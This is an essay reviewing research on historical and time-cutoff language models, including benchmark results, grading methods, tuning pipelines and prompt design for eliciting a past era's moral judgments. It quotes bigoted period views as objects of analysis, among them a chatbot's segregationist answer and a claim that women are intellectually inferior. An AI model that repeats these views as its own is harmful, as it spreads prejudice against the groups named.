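The claim is weaker as an account of voice. A corpus contains thousands of voices, and every answer has to resemble some more than others. Göttlich and colleagues warn on the project's page that published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints". Telling the model to answer as a school inspector should give more weight to inspectors' reports, much as using a reformer's phrase gives more weight to reform tracts. This does no harm if the corpus contains inspectors writing as themselves.

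Asking a model to speak as a writer of the past may do harm if its corpus mostly contains other people's imitations of that writer. By the end of the 1880s, critics called mock-antique prose "Wardour Street English", after a London street known for imitation antique furniture. A 1913 corpus includes plenty of historical fiction in that style, so a 1913 model told to speak as a medieval abbot might produce a Victorian novelist's idea of one. Cutoff models can role-play too, and asking them to impersonate someone from before their own period encourages it.

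In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a role comes from the model playing it. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's action with what the same model produced without the persona. Interviews within the story confirmed that the personas were still present, but the new versions all differed from the originals in the same way: they were flatter and cooler, and left tensions unresolved. A model could likewise keep up an inspector's manner while answering from its own defaults on whether the married teacher should keep her post. A cutoff model's defaults come largely from old text, which is the best reason to prefer one for the role.

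It takes some care to tell whether a model is speaking as someone from the past or only about the past. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a guide for grading replies that are supposed to come from a nineteenth-century person. A reply fails if it treats smartphones as familiar, or if it uses period vocabulary but describes the era from outside, for instance by stating that "the telegraph was invented in 1837". A reply that treats radio as current gets partial credit, because its speaker is from the past but from the wrong period. These rules would catch a superficial imitation, but an exaggerated one would probably pass, because a speaker who mentions God in every sentence still has a period outlook.

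### GPT-4o tries to write like 1913

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues tested whether instructions and examples were enough to make a modern model write in the style of the past. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. One passage from 1913 was about film projectors and ended with the use of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and mentioned wildlife and candid photography.

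The researchers also tried GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its continuation mentioned collodion paper and gelatine plates, as a photographer of the time might have, but it also included a less convincing warning that the picture would come out too dark if the temperature fell below 20 °C.

To compare the models on many passages, Underwood and colleagues trained another model to estimate when a text was published. They compared the estimated dates of each model's continuations with those of the books' own continuations, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples didn't help. After further training on about 2,000 period passages and their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini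 scored 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914.

Because a text can have the right estimated date and still contain the wrong ideas, the researchers ran a harder test using 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One encyclopedia entry placed Alsace in Germany, and another treated the vitamin deficiency beriberi as a fungal disease. A description of sunrise on the moon was full of colour, because nobody had yet seen photographs of an airless world. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and trained versions of GPT-4o-mini, each on four fifths of the pairs, so that each version answered only questions it hadn't seen.

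One group of experts judged whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. Another group saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and had to find the one from a period source.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the period source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini after further training | 80% | 30% |
| Genuine passage | not rated | 56% |

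The 80% figure is hard to interpret because nobody rated the genuine passages for plausibility. The experts also found individual answers difficult to judge. They often had to look up facts, and when judging attitudes they had to consider questions like "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" A researcher grading a model's moral judgments would have that difficulty with nearly every answer.

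The second test has a clearer baseline, since random guessing would pick each source 25% of the time. Readers chose the further-trained model's passage about that often, but they chose the genuine passage nearly twice as often. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the modern answers contained a disclaimer that nobody in 1914 could have written, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

These results are a starting point for judging newer models, which now imitate the style of a given date far better than GPT-4o did.

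### A benchmark built from 187 old texts

*Chronologic*, released in September 2026 by a team that includes the same three researchers, tests this ability on 866 questions. The questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, poetry and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. The team avoided famous works, which modern models may have memorised. To check for memorisation, they removed obscure names from 16 of the books and had four modern models fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

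In about two fifths of the questions (359), the model restores a missing phrase or sentence, a task known as cloze. In another 273, it writes a passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference and the ability to decline to answer. In one of these, the model has to give the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The right answer is "insufficient information", because the device didn't exist until the 1940s.

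Every question comes with a context statement. For factual questions, it may give only a nationality and a date, as in "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". For others, it describes a particular book and its author. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, and its context statement describes a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist. Basu answered that Indians themselves had introduced it, and that the Hindu College was founded long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which credited Macaulay's advocacy with deciding the matter.

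Both answers are authentic to 1922, and only the context statement determines which one is right. A researcher who asked a cutoff model the question without that statement would get some mixture of the nationalist's and the colonial official's views, and might mistake it for the opinion of the period.

### How the benchmark grades an answer

*Chronologic* works with either likelihood scoring or free generation, but free answers are much harder to grade. For 520 of the simpler questions, the modern model Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the generated answer with the genuine one, with neither labeled. The generated answer passes if it is at least as good. In checks on answers of known quality, this judge wrongly passed 2.7% and wrongly rejected 4.2%.

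The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, get partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the context better, guided by a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. Each answer then gets a strength θ, much like a chess rating, under the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The final score depends on how far the new answer's θ falls below the average θ of the genuine answers. The team set the scale so that an answer whose θ equals that average scores 90 out of 100.

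One question comes from an American army engineer writing about coastal defence in 1861, who asked whether new rifled guns would make large smooth-bore guns obsolete. The two genuine answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, averaging 2.87. GPT-4o wrote that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer got −1.65, which is 4.52 below the average and converts to a score of about 16. The judge didn't record its reasons, but one ground for rejecting an answer to this question was that it "knows too much about the future", and GPT-4o's phrase treats the outcome as settled when the engineer was still arguing about it.

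To check the grading, six people compared 90 pairs of answers, deliberately chosen to include many close pairs. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time. The grader therefore seems about as reliable as another reader on this sample, but readers often disagree about what fits a period.

Two smaller models grade style separately. One estimates an answer's date and compares its error with its errors on genuine passages of similar length and date. The other classifies prose as genuine period writing or model output. The team trained these judges because a modern reader can easily miss small differences. For example, an 1888 textbook stated that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model called the heart's contraction "the primary driver of blood flow". Every word of the second version existed in 1888, but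 "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also changes the meaning slightly, since "the real cause" implies that there is only one.

### Why talkie leads one ranking and trails in the other

In likelihood scoring, base talkie beat its modern twin and several versions of Qwen in every category. In free generation, it scored far below OpenAI's recent models. The table gives the free-generation scores. The last column is the average difference in years between an answer's estimated date and the date the question called for. Positive numbers mean the answers sound too late.

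| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | +30.2 |
| talkie, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | +12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, tuned | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | +84.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | +79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | +27.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | +6.6 |
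| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | +4.0 |

The two rankings don't cover the same models, because meaningful probabilities are hard to get from closed models and from models that reason at length before answering. Nobody knows, for example, how GPT-5.6 would do in likelihood scoring.

Likelihood scoring also demands much less of a model, since the model doesn't have to write anything, and familiarity with old prose helps a lot. *Chronologic* trained a small Qwen model further on just 119 old volumes, which raised its score on cloze questions from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to base talkie's 39.5%. Its score on writing tasks rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%, against talkie's 24.9%, and its knowledge score fell slightly. A large part of talkie's lead on cloze questions may therefore come from style.

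In free generation, a model has to understand the instruction, work out what the speaker would think, and put it into words. Tuned talkie chose the genuine text on 37.4% of cloze questions in likelihood scoring but scored 6.3 when it had to write the missing text. The instructions for that task are complicated. One gives a paragraph about Argentine trade with a gap labelled "missing clause revising an implied expectation" and asks for a clause that fits. A 1930 corpus contains few exercises like this, so the test format is an anachronistic framing and may account for some of talkie's low score. Repeating the questions in the style of a period schoolbook would show how much the format lowers the score.

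Talkie is also a small model with weak tuning, while GPT-5.6 can reason at length before it answers. Levine and colleagues tuned talkie using feedback from a modern model, and in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, they acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behaviour anachronistic. On writing tasks, tuned talkie still beat Qwen 2.5 72B, which has more than five times as many parameters. It also scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-4o, but *Chronologic* treats gaps of less than 11 points as unreliable.

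In the human comparisons, each 10 points of difference between two models added about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader preferred the stronger model's answer. If that rate holds for larger gaps, the 38.8-point gap between talkie and GPT-5.6 means that readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer about 69% of the time.

Talkie's date errors also bear on the claim that time-locked models embody their data. When a question asked for a writer from an earlier decade, tuned talkie's prose sounded about 13 years too late on average. *Chronologic* suggests this is because talkie's corpus probably contains more text from its later decades. Training on text from the 1840s therefore doesn't automatically make talkie write like someone from the 1840s. It has to imitate such a writer, as modern models do, and by this measure GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra imitate the style of the requested period better.

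Some wrong answers in the error analysis reverse the genuine one while keeping most of its wording, so style can't easily give them away. In likelihood scoring, these reversed answers beat the genuine answer only 17% of the time, compared with 55% for wrong answers written by language models. This suggests that probabilities can reflect what a passage claims as well as how old it sounds, which is mildly encouraging for moral questions. But reversing a sentence can also make it clumsy. In the passage on Argentine trade, the genuine clause predicts that French trade will flourish "wherever there are women and luxury", and the reversed version has it wither "wherever there are scarcity and simplicity". A model might give the reversed version a lower probability only because people seldom write such things.

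### Shuffling the context statements

To test whether the context statements matter, *Chronologic* shuffled them among the questions and retested GPT-5.4, so a question about the soul could come with instructions to answer like an engineer.

| Kind of question | Right context | Wrong context | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 89.9 | 83.7 | 6.2 |
| Generation | 68.0 | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge | 93.1 | 85.9 | 7.2 |

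The drop was largest for writing tasks, where the right answer depends most on who is speaking. At the rate found in the human comparisons, a difference of 13.7 points means readers would prefer the answer written with the right context about 57% of the time. The score of 54.3 is still well above GPT-4.1's 44.0 with the right context, so the question alone must reveal a good deal about the answer, as when a question about the seacoast guns of 1861 narrows down the possible speakers.

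The experiment shows that framing affects the answers, but it doesn't show that modern wording produces modern judgments. The questions stayed the same, and the shuffled statements described other writers of the same century. The grader still checked whether each answer fitted the original context, so a lower score could mean a different opinion, a different genre or confusion. The experiment used GPT-5.4, a modern model that follows instructions closely, and the team didn't repeat it with talkie, which might ignore or misread a context statement. A test of judgment would keep the speaker fixed, ask the question in both modern and period wording, and record which side each answer took.

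The context statements pose a further problem for a model with a cutoff. One introduces Basu as a physician, nationalist and historian and his book as "a history published in 1922", which is how a librarian or a later scholar would describe them. Basu didn't begin his chapters that way. Another statement introduces an 1892 story about Alaska as "a novel with ethnographic elements" by "an American writer born in 1853", as a modern reference work would. If a cutoff model infers its latent source from the first lines, these lines point to a catalogue or a literary history written after the book, and the model may continue in that voice instead of the author's.

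TypewriterLM's training data stops in 1913, so a book of 1922 also lies in its future, and the context statement gives it later information, although only a date and a title. Modern models don't have this problem because they were trained on many reference works that describe old books in this way. The context statements may therefore help GPT-5.4 more than they help talkie, which would bias comparisons between the two in GPT-5.4's favor.

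### Too many thees and thous

GPT-6 Astra's answers sound, on average, only four years later than the questions require, but they are still recognisably imitations. The *Chronologic* team read recent models' answers and found that they exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present-day norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where the context doesn't call for it, and women are excessively pious. The team call this by its old name, "Wardour Street".

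A dating judge can easily miss such exaggeration, because a passage with too many archaisms in one sentence and modern syntax in the next may still get the right date. The writing scores reflect it better. The highest is 71.7, while genuine answers average 90, and the team conclude that chatbots asked to simulate the past still produce noticeable pastiche. But the benchmark doesn't score caricature separately, and some of the 18-point gap must come from wrong facts, ill-fitting opinions and hindsight. The team's own reading is the only evidence that exaggeration is the typical fault.

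Pastiche can be too vague as well as too colourful. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5, a modern model, had to pick out the fakes from a set of sentences about sleeves, all supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It rejected one that described a sleeve widening toward the elbow and ending in "a narrow frill of lace, which gives a light and graceful effect". It explained that a fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve. The genuine sentence named piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace and did not praise the effect.

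In a study of moral judgment, an exaggerated "thou" is mostly harmless, but exaggerated piety can change the verdict. A modern model told to speak as a mother in 1884 might condemn a married woman's job on scriptural grounds that few real mothers would have thought of. Such caricature makes answers more severe than the opinions of the era, whereas modern wording is usually suspected of pulling them toward the present. Anyone who used these caricatured answers to measure how values have changed since 1884 would overestimate the change.

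Asking for "the Victorian view" probably makes caricature worse. *Chronologic* warns that such a request will produce stilted references to propriety, and that people in 1876 differed from each other as much as people do in 2026. The specific context statements are partly meant to prevent this, but models given them still produced caricatures.

Cutoff models should be less likely to exaggerate their own period, because its prose is ordinary in their training data. Nobody has yet measured whether talkie is less prone to caricature. The style judge used to detect machine prose gave tuned talkie 32.1 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 23.7, but the team advise against relying on this score because further training on period text can easily raise it. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 340 period examples scored 88.4, but its cloze score fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

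### Reflection against ignorance

The *Chronologic* team expect reflection to help models more than ignorance of later history would, mainly because models can often recognise their own failures. The team asked each model to choose between the genuine passage and an answer of its own that had scored under 50. The reasoning models picked the genuine passage 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can do this could in principle write several drafts and discard the worst.

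Progress on the writing tasks is another point in favour of modern models. Scores rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 44.0 for GPT-4.1 and 71.7 for GPT-5.6, though probably no company was aiming for this improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher, at 71.4.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. In the forced choice, a model may pick the genuine passage because the other one reads like machine prose, as the vague sentence about sleeves did. Noticing that depends more on familiarity with language models' writing than on understanding 1871. The scores also can't separate the effect of knowing the future from the effects of other differences between GPT-5.6 and talkie, including GPT-5.6's tuning and its ability to reason before answering. A fair test would compare two models of the same size, both able to reason and trained the same way, except that only one had text written after 1930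 in its training data. No such pair exists, and the supply of old text may be too small to train one.

GPT-4o's remark about rifled guns supports the view of Göttlich and colleagues that prompts can't fully remove hindsight, but GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. A stronger argument for cutoff models is that researchers could use a good enough one to estimate how probable an answer was in the writing of the time, and how that probability would change if the speaker were a clergyman instead of a reformer. Free generation shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer, so these estimates would have to come from likelihood scoring, as in the proposed experiment with the 1910 conduct book.

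*Chronologic* can also include only questions to which somebody's answer survives, and a historian who has that answer doesn't need a model. On a question with no surviving answer, such as what a particular town's parents thought of their married schoolteacher, a reflective modern model would draw on what later historians have concluded about similar towns. Its answer might well be more accurate than talkie's. But if it agreed with the historians, that wouldn't independently support their view, because the model was trained on their work.

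## What users and developers have observed in released historical chatbots

*Chronologic* gives every model a date and a kind of writer to speak for. Most people who use talkie's public chat page, online since April 2026, specify neither. They type a question in present-day English, and the date and speaker depend on how the model interprets it. Several users have published the results, usually as a few selected answers or a screenshot. These are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they include moral questions as people today ask them, which the experiments mostly leave out.

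### The year talkie answers from

The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports asking it "what year is it?" in 100 separate runs. The median answer was around 1860, about 70 years before the model's 1930 cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, the president in 1930. Another answer named James Buchanan and said that Lincoln was expected to succeed him, which fits only 1860 and the first weeks of 1861.

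Anyone who treats talkie's answers as views from 1930 could therefore get a judgment from a very different society, such as that of 1860, when slavery was legal in the South and no American state let women vote for president. Levine and colleagues chose 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then, not to mark a period of opinion.

Answers to other users also jump between decades. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when a journalist asked about life in 2026, talkie predicted steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so this forecast fits the mid-nineteenth century better. But when the journalist asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", which nobody could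 have written before 1918. Unlike the question about 2026, this one implies that there has already been a first world war, which may have moved the answer to the 1920s.

It isn't clear why the median falls near 1860. The corpus may be the reason, but *Chronologic* found that talkie's prose tends to sound too late for the date requested, which suggests that later decades are well represented. The question may also matter, since people seldom ask in print what year it is, and those who do may be characters in older novels. Breen suspects the tuning. He writes that the base model knows about the 1920s "perfectly well", but that the chat version is closer to the late Victorian period because developers tuned it on books such as an 1859 etiquette manual. Testing this explanation would require a count of the dates the base model gives, which he doesn't provide.

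Breen also asked talkie for poems. One request produced rhymed verse in the manner of Tennyson, which he attributes partly to the capital D in "Discoveries", because it looks mid-nineteenth-century. A request in a more modern tone produced something closer to the 1920s, which talkie presented as a poem from *The New York Times*. A request in an eighteenth-century style produced a more traditional rhyme scheme, but he couldn't get the model to imitate much earlier styles, probably because it was trained on too little earlier text.

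The latent-source account predicts this result, which suggests that even a small cue might be enough. But two runs of the same request would also have produced two different poems. To show that tone made the difference, someone would have to generate many poems from each version of the request and have a judge estimate their dates without knowing which version produced each poem.

The speaver varies as well as the date. In 70 runs, Breen asked talkie for its profession, age and place of residence. The speakers were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often from London, with professions such as physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a person who sets type). These are roughly the people who wrote and printed English books in the nineteenth century. Talkie is thus likely to answer a question that begins "Would you…" as a male professional in London, even if the user had an American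 mother in mind.

A later project, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, shows how easily the model's stated identity changes. Breen asks it "Who are you?" while turning single neurons inside the model up or down. The replies include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. These examples were picked for surprise and readability from thousands of trials, and according to the site, they don't establish how common such replies are. Ordinary users can't adjust neurons, so the result from the 70 runs is more useful to them.

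### The question about a Black professor

In July 2026, three doctoral students, Polay, Farr and Jack, two in history and one in computer science, published a sharp criticism of talkie titled *The Archive is Not a Toy*. It includes a screenshot in which a user asks, "would you let a black professor teach your child?" Talkie refuses because it says the association would harm the child, and adds, "Black and white should be kept separate."

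A cutoff model gave a segregationist answer to a question that a user asked in 2026, in the English of 2026. Modern framing therefore doesn't always lead such a model to present-day opinions.

The example shows less clearly what the framing did do. The question leaves the judgment open, unlike "Is it gender discrimination to fire a teacher for getting married?", which contains a modern verdict that the model could repeat. It also uses "black", which is neutral today but was a ruder word to many readers in 1930. If hostile writers used that word more often, the anachronism may have made a hostile answer more likely, pushing the model away from present-day opinion. A simple test would be to ask "Would you send your child to a colored teacher?" many times and compare the answers.

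The question also leaves the parent's race open, and talkie answered as a white parent. A Black parent or a reader of *The Crisis*, the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which had campaigned against segregation since 1910, could have been asked the same question in 1930. Polay and colleagues' main objection is similar. They argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate the corpus and that much of what other people wrote was never printed or digitised, so the chatbot "speaks confidently for the past in the voice of its narrowest slice". In another example, they point out that when talkie calls women intellectually inferior to men, a casual user has no reason to see this as one group's view rather than a generally accepted belief.

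Nobody outside the project can check the makeup of the corpus, because the developers have not released it. But Breen's 70 runs suggest the same thing, even though he is much friendlier to the project and advised the developers as a volunteer. Farr met two of the developers five months before the release and reports that they showed only vague interest in questions about what the corpus would leave out.

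Some evidence suggests that such answers affect what people believe about the past. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, the belief in moral decline disappeared after a session with talkie because participants rated the people of a century ago lower, not because they rated people today higher. This happened even though participants knew that the model was trained on old text. They had mostly discussed contested subjects such as abortion and interracial marriage, which the researchers think may account for part of the change.

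### Whether to add guardrails

Developers of ordinary chatbots train them not to produce bigoted answers. Talkie's developers declined to do this because it would mean putting "their thumb on the scale", a phrase that Polay and colleagues quote. The critics reply that choosing the training data had already biased the chatbot's answers.

Both points seem right, but they concern different problems. A narrow corpus makes the model a poor guide to what most people thought. Training it to avoid prejudice would make it a poor guide even to its own corpus, because its answers would reflect present-day values instead of the sources. A historian who wants to know how talkie's sources discussed segregation needs answers that reflect those sources, even when they are offensive.

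After the release, the developers added a second model that checks messages on the chat page. It hides an answer like the one about the professor behind a notice that the answer may be inappropriate, with a button to show it anyway. This doesn't change talkie's probabilities, so it avoids the developers' objection. But Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice explaining that the answer is probably incomplete and, at best, a narrow view of the past, which would help a casual user more.

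Luo and colleagues are more cautious and plan both safety warnings and guardrails for future public releases of TypewriterLM.

### One answer and how often it occurs

A single segregationist answer disproves the claim that modern questions always get modern answers, but it gives almost no evidence of how often talkie answers that way. If one random run gives a particular verdict, the 95% confidence interval for that verdict's true frequency is 2.5% to 100%. If 25 out of 25 runs give it, the lower limit rises to about 86%. A published screenshot is weaker evidence of frequency than a random run because someone chose it.

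Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers from talkie for each of their moral items. The stated reasons almost never repeated, so they could count only the verdicts.

The same study, from September 2026, contains the largest set of ordinary users' questions so far. The 121 people assigned to talkie could ask it anything at the end, and many asked about women, race and homosexuality in present-day terms, such as "Do you believe that every race is equal?" Some then challenged the model because its answers supported equality in the abstract but were harsh about particular groups.

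That contradiction could come from the wording. The word "equal" may steer the model toward texts that praise equality, and a question about a particular group may steer it toward texts about that group. The contradiction could also come from the period, when many people both praised equality and defended segregation. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the same question in two wordings, and one researcher read the transcripts and grouped them by topic without a formal coding scheme.

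### What chat tuning adds to every prompt

The chat page's software places each user's question in a chat format before sending it to talkie. The model has learned from tuning what kind of text follows in that format, so the tuning examples influence the answer even when the user's wording is neutral.

Levine and colleagues tuned talkie in three stages, starting with pairs of requests and replies they made from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. Etiquette manuals usually give confident instructions on how to behave, so a model tuned on them may answer a disputed moral question as if it were a point of manners.

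In the second stage, talkie answered invented requests, such as summarising a document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of answers the judge prefers. In theory, the result is

P_new(answer | prompt) ∝ P_old(answer | prompt) × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward implied by the judge's preferences and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes ordinary prose nine times out of ten and a list once, and that the judge's taste for lists multiplies their odds by 27. The odds of a list go from 1:9 to 3:1, so 75% of the answers are now lists. No fact from after 1930 has entered the model.

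Something like this seems to have happened to an earlier, smaller version of talkie, which came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the list-format articles common on the web. If the judge, Claude, also slightly preferred balanced or tactful answers, training would shift talkie's moral verdicts in the same way, and readers would find that much harder to notice than a change in style. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not its opinions, so any such shift would be a side effect, and nobody has measured it. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but part of that gain may reflect Claude's preferences, since its ratings were also used to train talkie.

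In the third stage, the developers generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6 and trained talkie on the better ones. This taught talkie to converse with a modern partner. It may also have taught the model to smoothly answer modern questions that would have puzzled someone from 1930. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges.

Other small projects have made similar compromises. Willison (2026) recounts in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* that the model's developer first tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, which supplied too few exchanges, and then dialogue from the training books, which worked poorly. Conversations written by two modern models solved the problem.

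### Replies made only from old words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the replies used to tune TypewriterLM, their 1913 model. Their method, lexically grounded instruction tuning, starts from a passage *p* in a source from before the cutoff. A reply passes only if each of its words belongs to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program discards any reply that breaks the rule, apart from small allowances for word endings and scanning errors.

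Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit finished replies, and human reviewers checked them. Luo and colleagues then trained their own 1913 base model on these question-and-reply pairs and used it to write the questions for the larger set.

The rule controls vocabulary much better than opinion. It can stop a reply from mentioning "gender discrimination", but not from reversing the author's judgment. If a passage read "A married woman ought not to keep her post", the reply "A married woman ought to keep her post" would pass because it uses only words from the passage.

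TypewriterLM was only slightly less useful than GPT-1900, which learned from replies that a modern model wrote freely. On 376 requests suitable for a historical model, GPT-4o-mini preferred TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time when TypewriterLM was tuned on the smaller of two datasets, and 42.0% of the time when it was tuned on the larger. GPT-4o-mini is also a modern model, so it may have favored GPT-1900's style.

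In the History-Event test by Luo and colleagues, bits per byte for events before the cutoff roughly indicate how much tuning changed each model.

| Model | Tuning replies | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Old manuals, then training with Claude | 1.138 | 1.320 |
| GPT-1900 | Written freely by a modern model | 1.455 | 1.541 |
| TypewriterLM, larger set | Restricted to old words | 1.235 | 1.227 |
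| TypewriterLM, smaller set | Restricted to old words | 1.235 | 1.958 |

Luo and colleagues kept the smaller set small partly to limit drift from the base model's historical language. By this measure it caused the most drift, perhaps because training went over those examples 15 times and the larger set only once. The figures don't show that tuning made the models more modern. The descriptions are in modern English, so a more modern model should predict them better, but three of the four tuned versions predicted them worse.

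Göttlich and colleagues describe the strictest policy. They say they trained and tuned Ranke-4B only on texts available before each cutoff, though their article doesn't explain where the example questions came from. In an online discussion, Göttlich said that they drop documents with doubtful dates, use the latest date when several are possible, and check during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after it. Those checks would catch leaked facts, but not a habit of tact or balance picked up from the tuning examples.

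Breen suggests tuning copies of one base model on different kinds of old text, such as the records of London's Old Bailey court, apothecaries' manuals or the incident reports of railway conductors in colonial India, because he wants to hear the different voices. A researcher could also use these models to see how much of a verdict comes from tuning, by asking each one whether the married teacher should keep her post and changing nothing else.

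## How to write and check prompts that elicit an era's judgment

A researcher learns little from asking several models whether a married teacher should keep her post if the question meant something else in 1930. Writing a sound question and checking it each take several steps. Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure, and some of the steps are only reasoned proposals.

| Step | What supports it |
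|---|---|
| Define the judgment | Survey experiments on people |
| Check each word's date and sense | Cutoff models' known misreadings; nobody has tested the remedy |
| Remove presuppositions and moral words | Yakura and colleagues did this with talkie but didn't measure the effect |
| Choose a period document form | Context changed a modern model's answers in *Chronologic*; a proposal for cutoff models |
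| Write several paraphrases | Tests on people and modern models |
| Take answer options from period texts | *Chronologic* did this for other kinds of question; a proposal for moral ones |
| Use likelihood scoring and free answers | The two methods ranked models differently in *Chronologic* |
| Compare wordings on a cutoff model and its modern twin | A proposal |
| Calibrate on documented answers | Yakura and colleagues tried it on eight items |
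| Compare scales with vignettes | Tests on people; a proposal for models |

### Deciding which judgment to ask for

The question "Should married women keep paid work?" covers several disputes. In April 1927 the House of Commons debated a bill to stop public authorities from dismissing women for marrying. According to Hansard (1927), the official report of debates, the member who seconded the bill agreed that a married woman's place was generally in the home, but denied that the state had any right to make that compulsory. That member would therefore have said yes to "Should a wife stay at home?" and no to "Should the council dismiss her?"

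A condition in the question can matter just as much. In 1977 the American General Social Survey asked whether people approved of a married woman holding a job when her husband could support her, "if there is a limited number of jobs". Based on the counts in the survey's *feworkif* table, 35% approved and 62% disapproved. Without that condition, disapproval was 34% in 1972 and 24% in 1982, according to SSRIC, a teaching resource on survey data. A 1930 model might answer as if jobs were scarce even when the question doesn't say so, because many of its texts contain arguments about a job shortage.

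A usable way to define the question for talkie, the 1930 model, would be "Should a school board, in ordinary times, require its women teachers to resign when they marry?" The answer will reflect the views in surviving print rather than public opinion.

### Finding the words

Most of the wording comes from period texts. Hansard (1913) records that in July a member of Parliament asked whether any rule required a woman teacher in Ireland "to resign her position on marriage". *No More Married Teachers*, a newspaper report on Papers Past, reports that ten years later a committee in London decided that newly appointed women teachers "shall resign on marriage". This wording therefore suits both a 1913 model and a 1930 model.

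Wording taken from the period is still not neutral. The people who made rules requiring women to leave work on marriage wrote of women resigning, while the promoters of the 1927 bill wrote of authorities dismissing them. The National Archives' *Married Women's Employment Bill* (1927) forbids dismissal "on the ground only that she is married". The word "only" left authorities free to dismiss a married woman for doing her job badly, but in a short prompt it could suggest that marriage was a poor reason. A researcher can leave out "only" and write one version of the prompt in each side's wording.

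| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Period, rule-makers' phrase | Should a school board require a woman teacher to resign her position on marriage? |
| Period, reformers' phrase | Should a school board dismiss a woman teacher on the ground that she is married? |
| Modern idiom | Should a school district make a female teacher quit her job when she gets married? |
| Modern concept | From the standpoint of gender equality, should a school board require a woman teacher to resign her position on marriage? |

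The last two versions separate two changes that usually occur together. The third puts the question in present-day English without adding an idea, and the fourth adds a present-day idea to the period question. The same set of answers fits all four versions, but it doesn't fit "Is it gender discrimination to fire a teacher for getting married?"

The next step is to check every word. A dictionary with dated quotations, such as the *Oxford English Dictionary*, shows when a sense first appeared in print. A dated corpus, such as the 400-million-word Corpus of Historical American English, shows how common that sense was and which words surrounded it. The best corpus is the model's own training text. Luo and colleagues have released the training text for their 1913 model, but talkie's developers haven't released theirs.

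A word can pass the date check and still skew the answer. "Feminism" was in print by 1913, but a *New York Times* editorial that year called it a "comparatively new and distressing malady". Jacobin's *How Teachers Won the Right to Get Pregnant* (2021) quotes the editorial, which concerned a New York teacher who lost her post after taking time off to give birth. A question that mentions feminism may therefore lead a 1913 model toward the views of feminism's critics.

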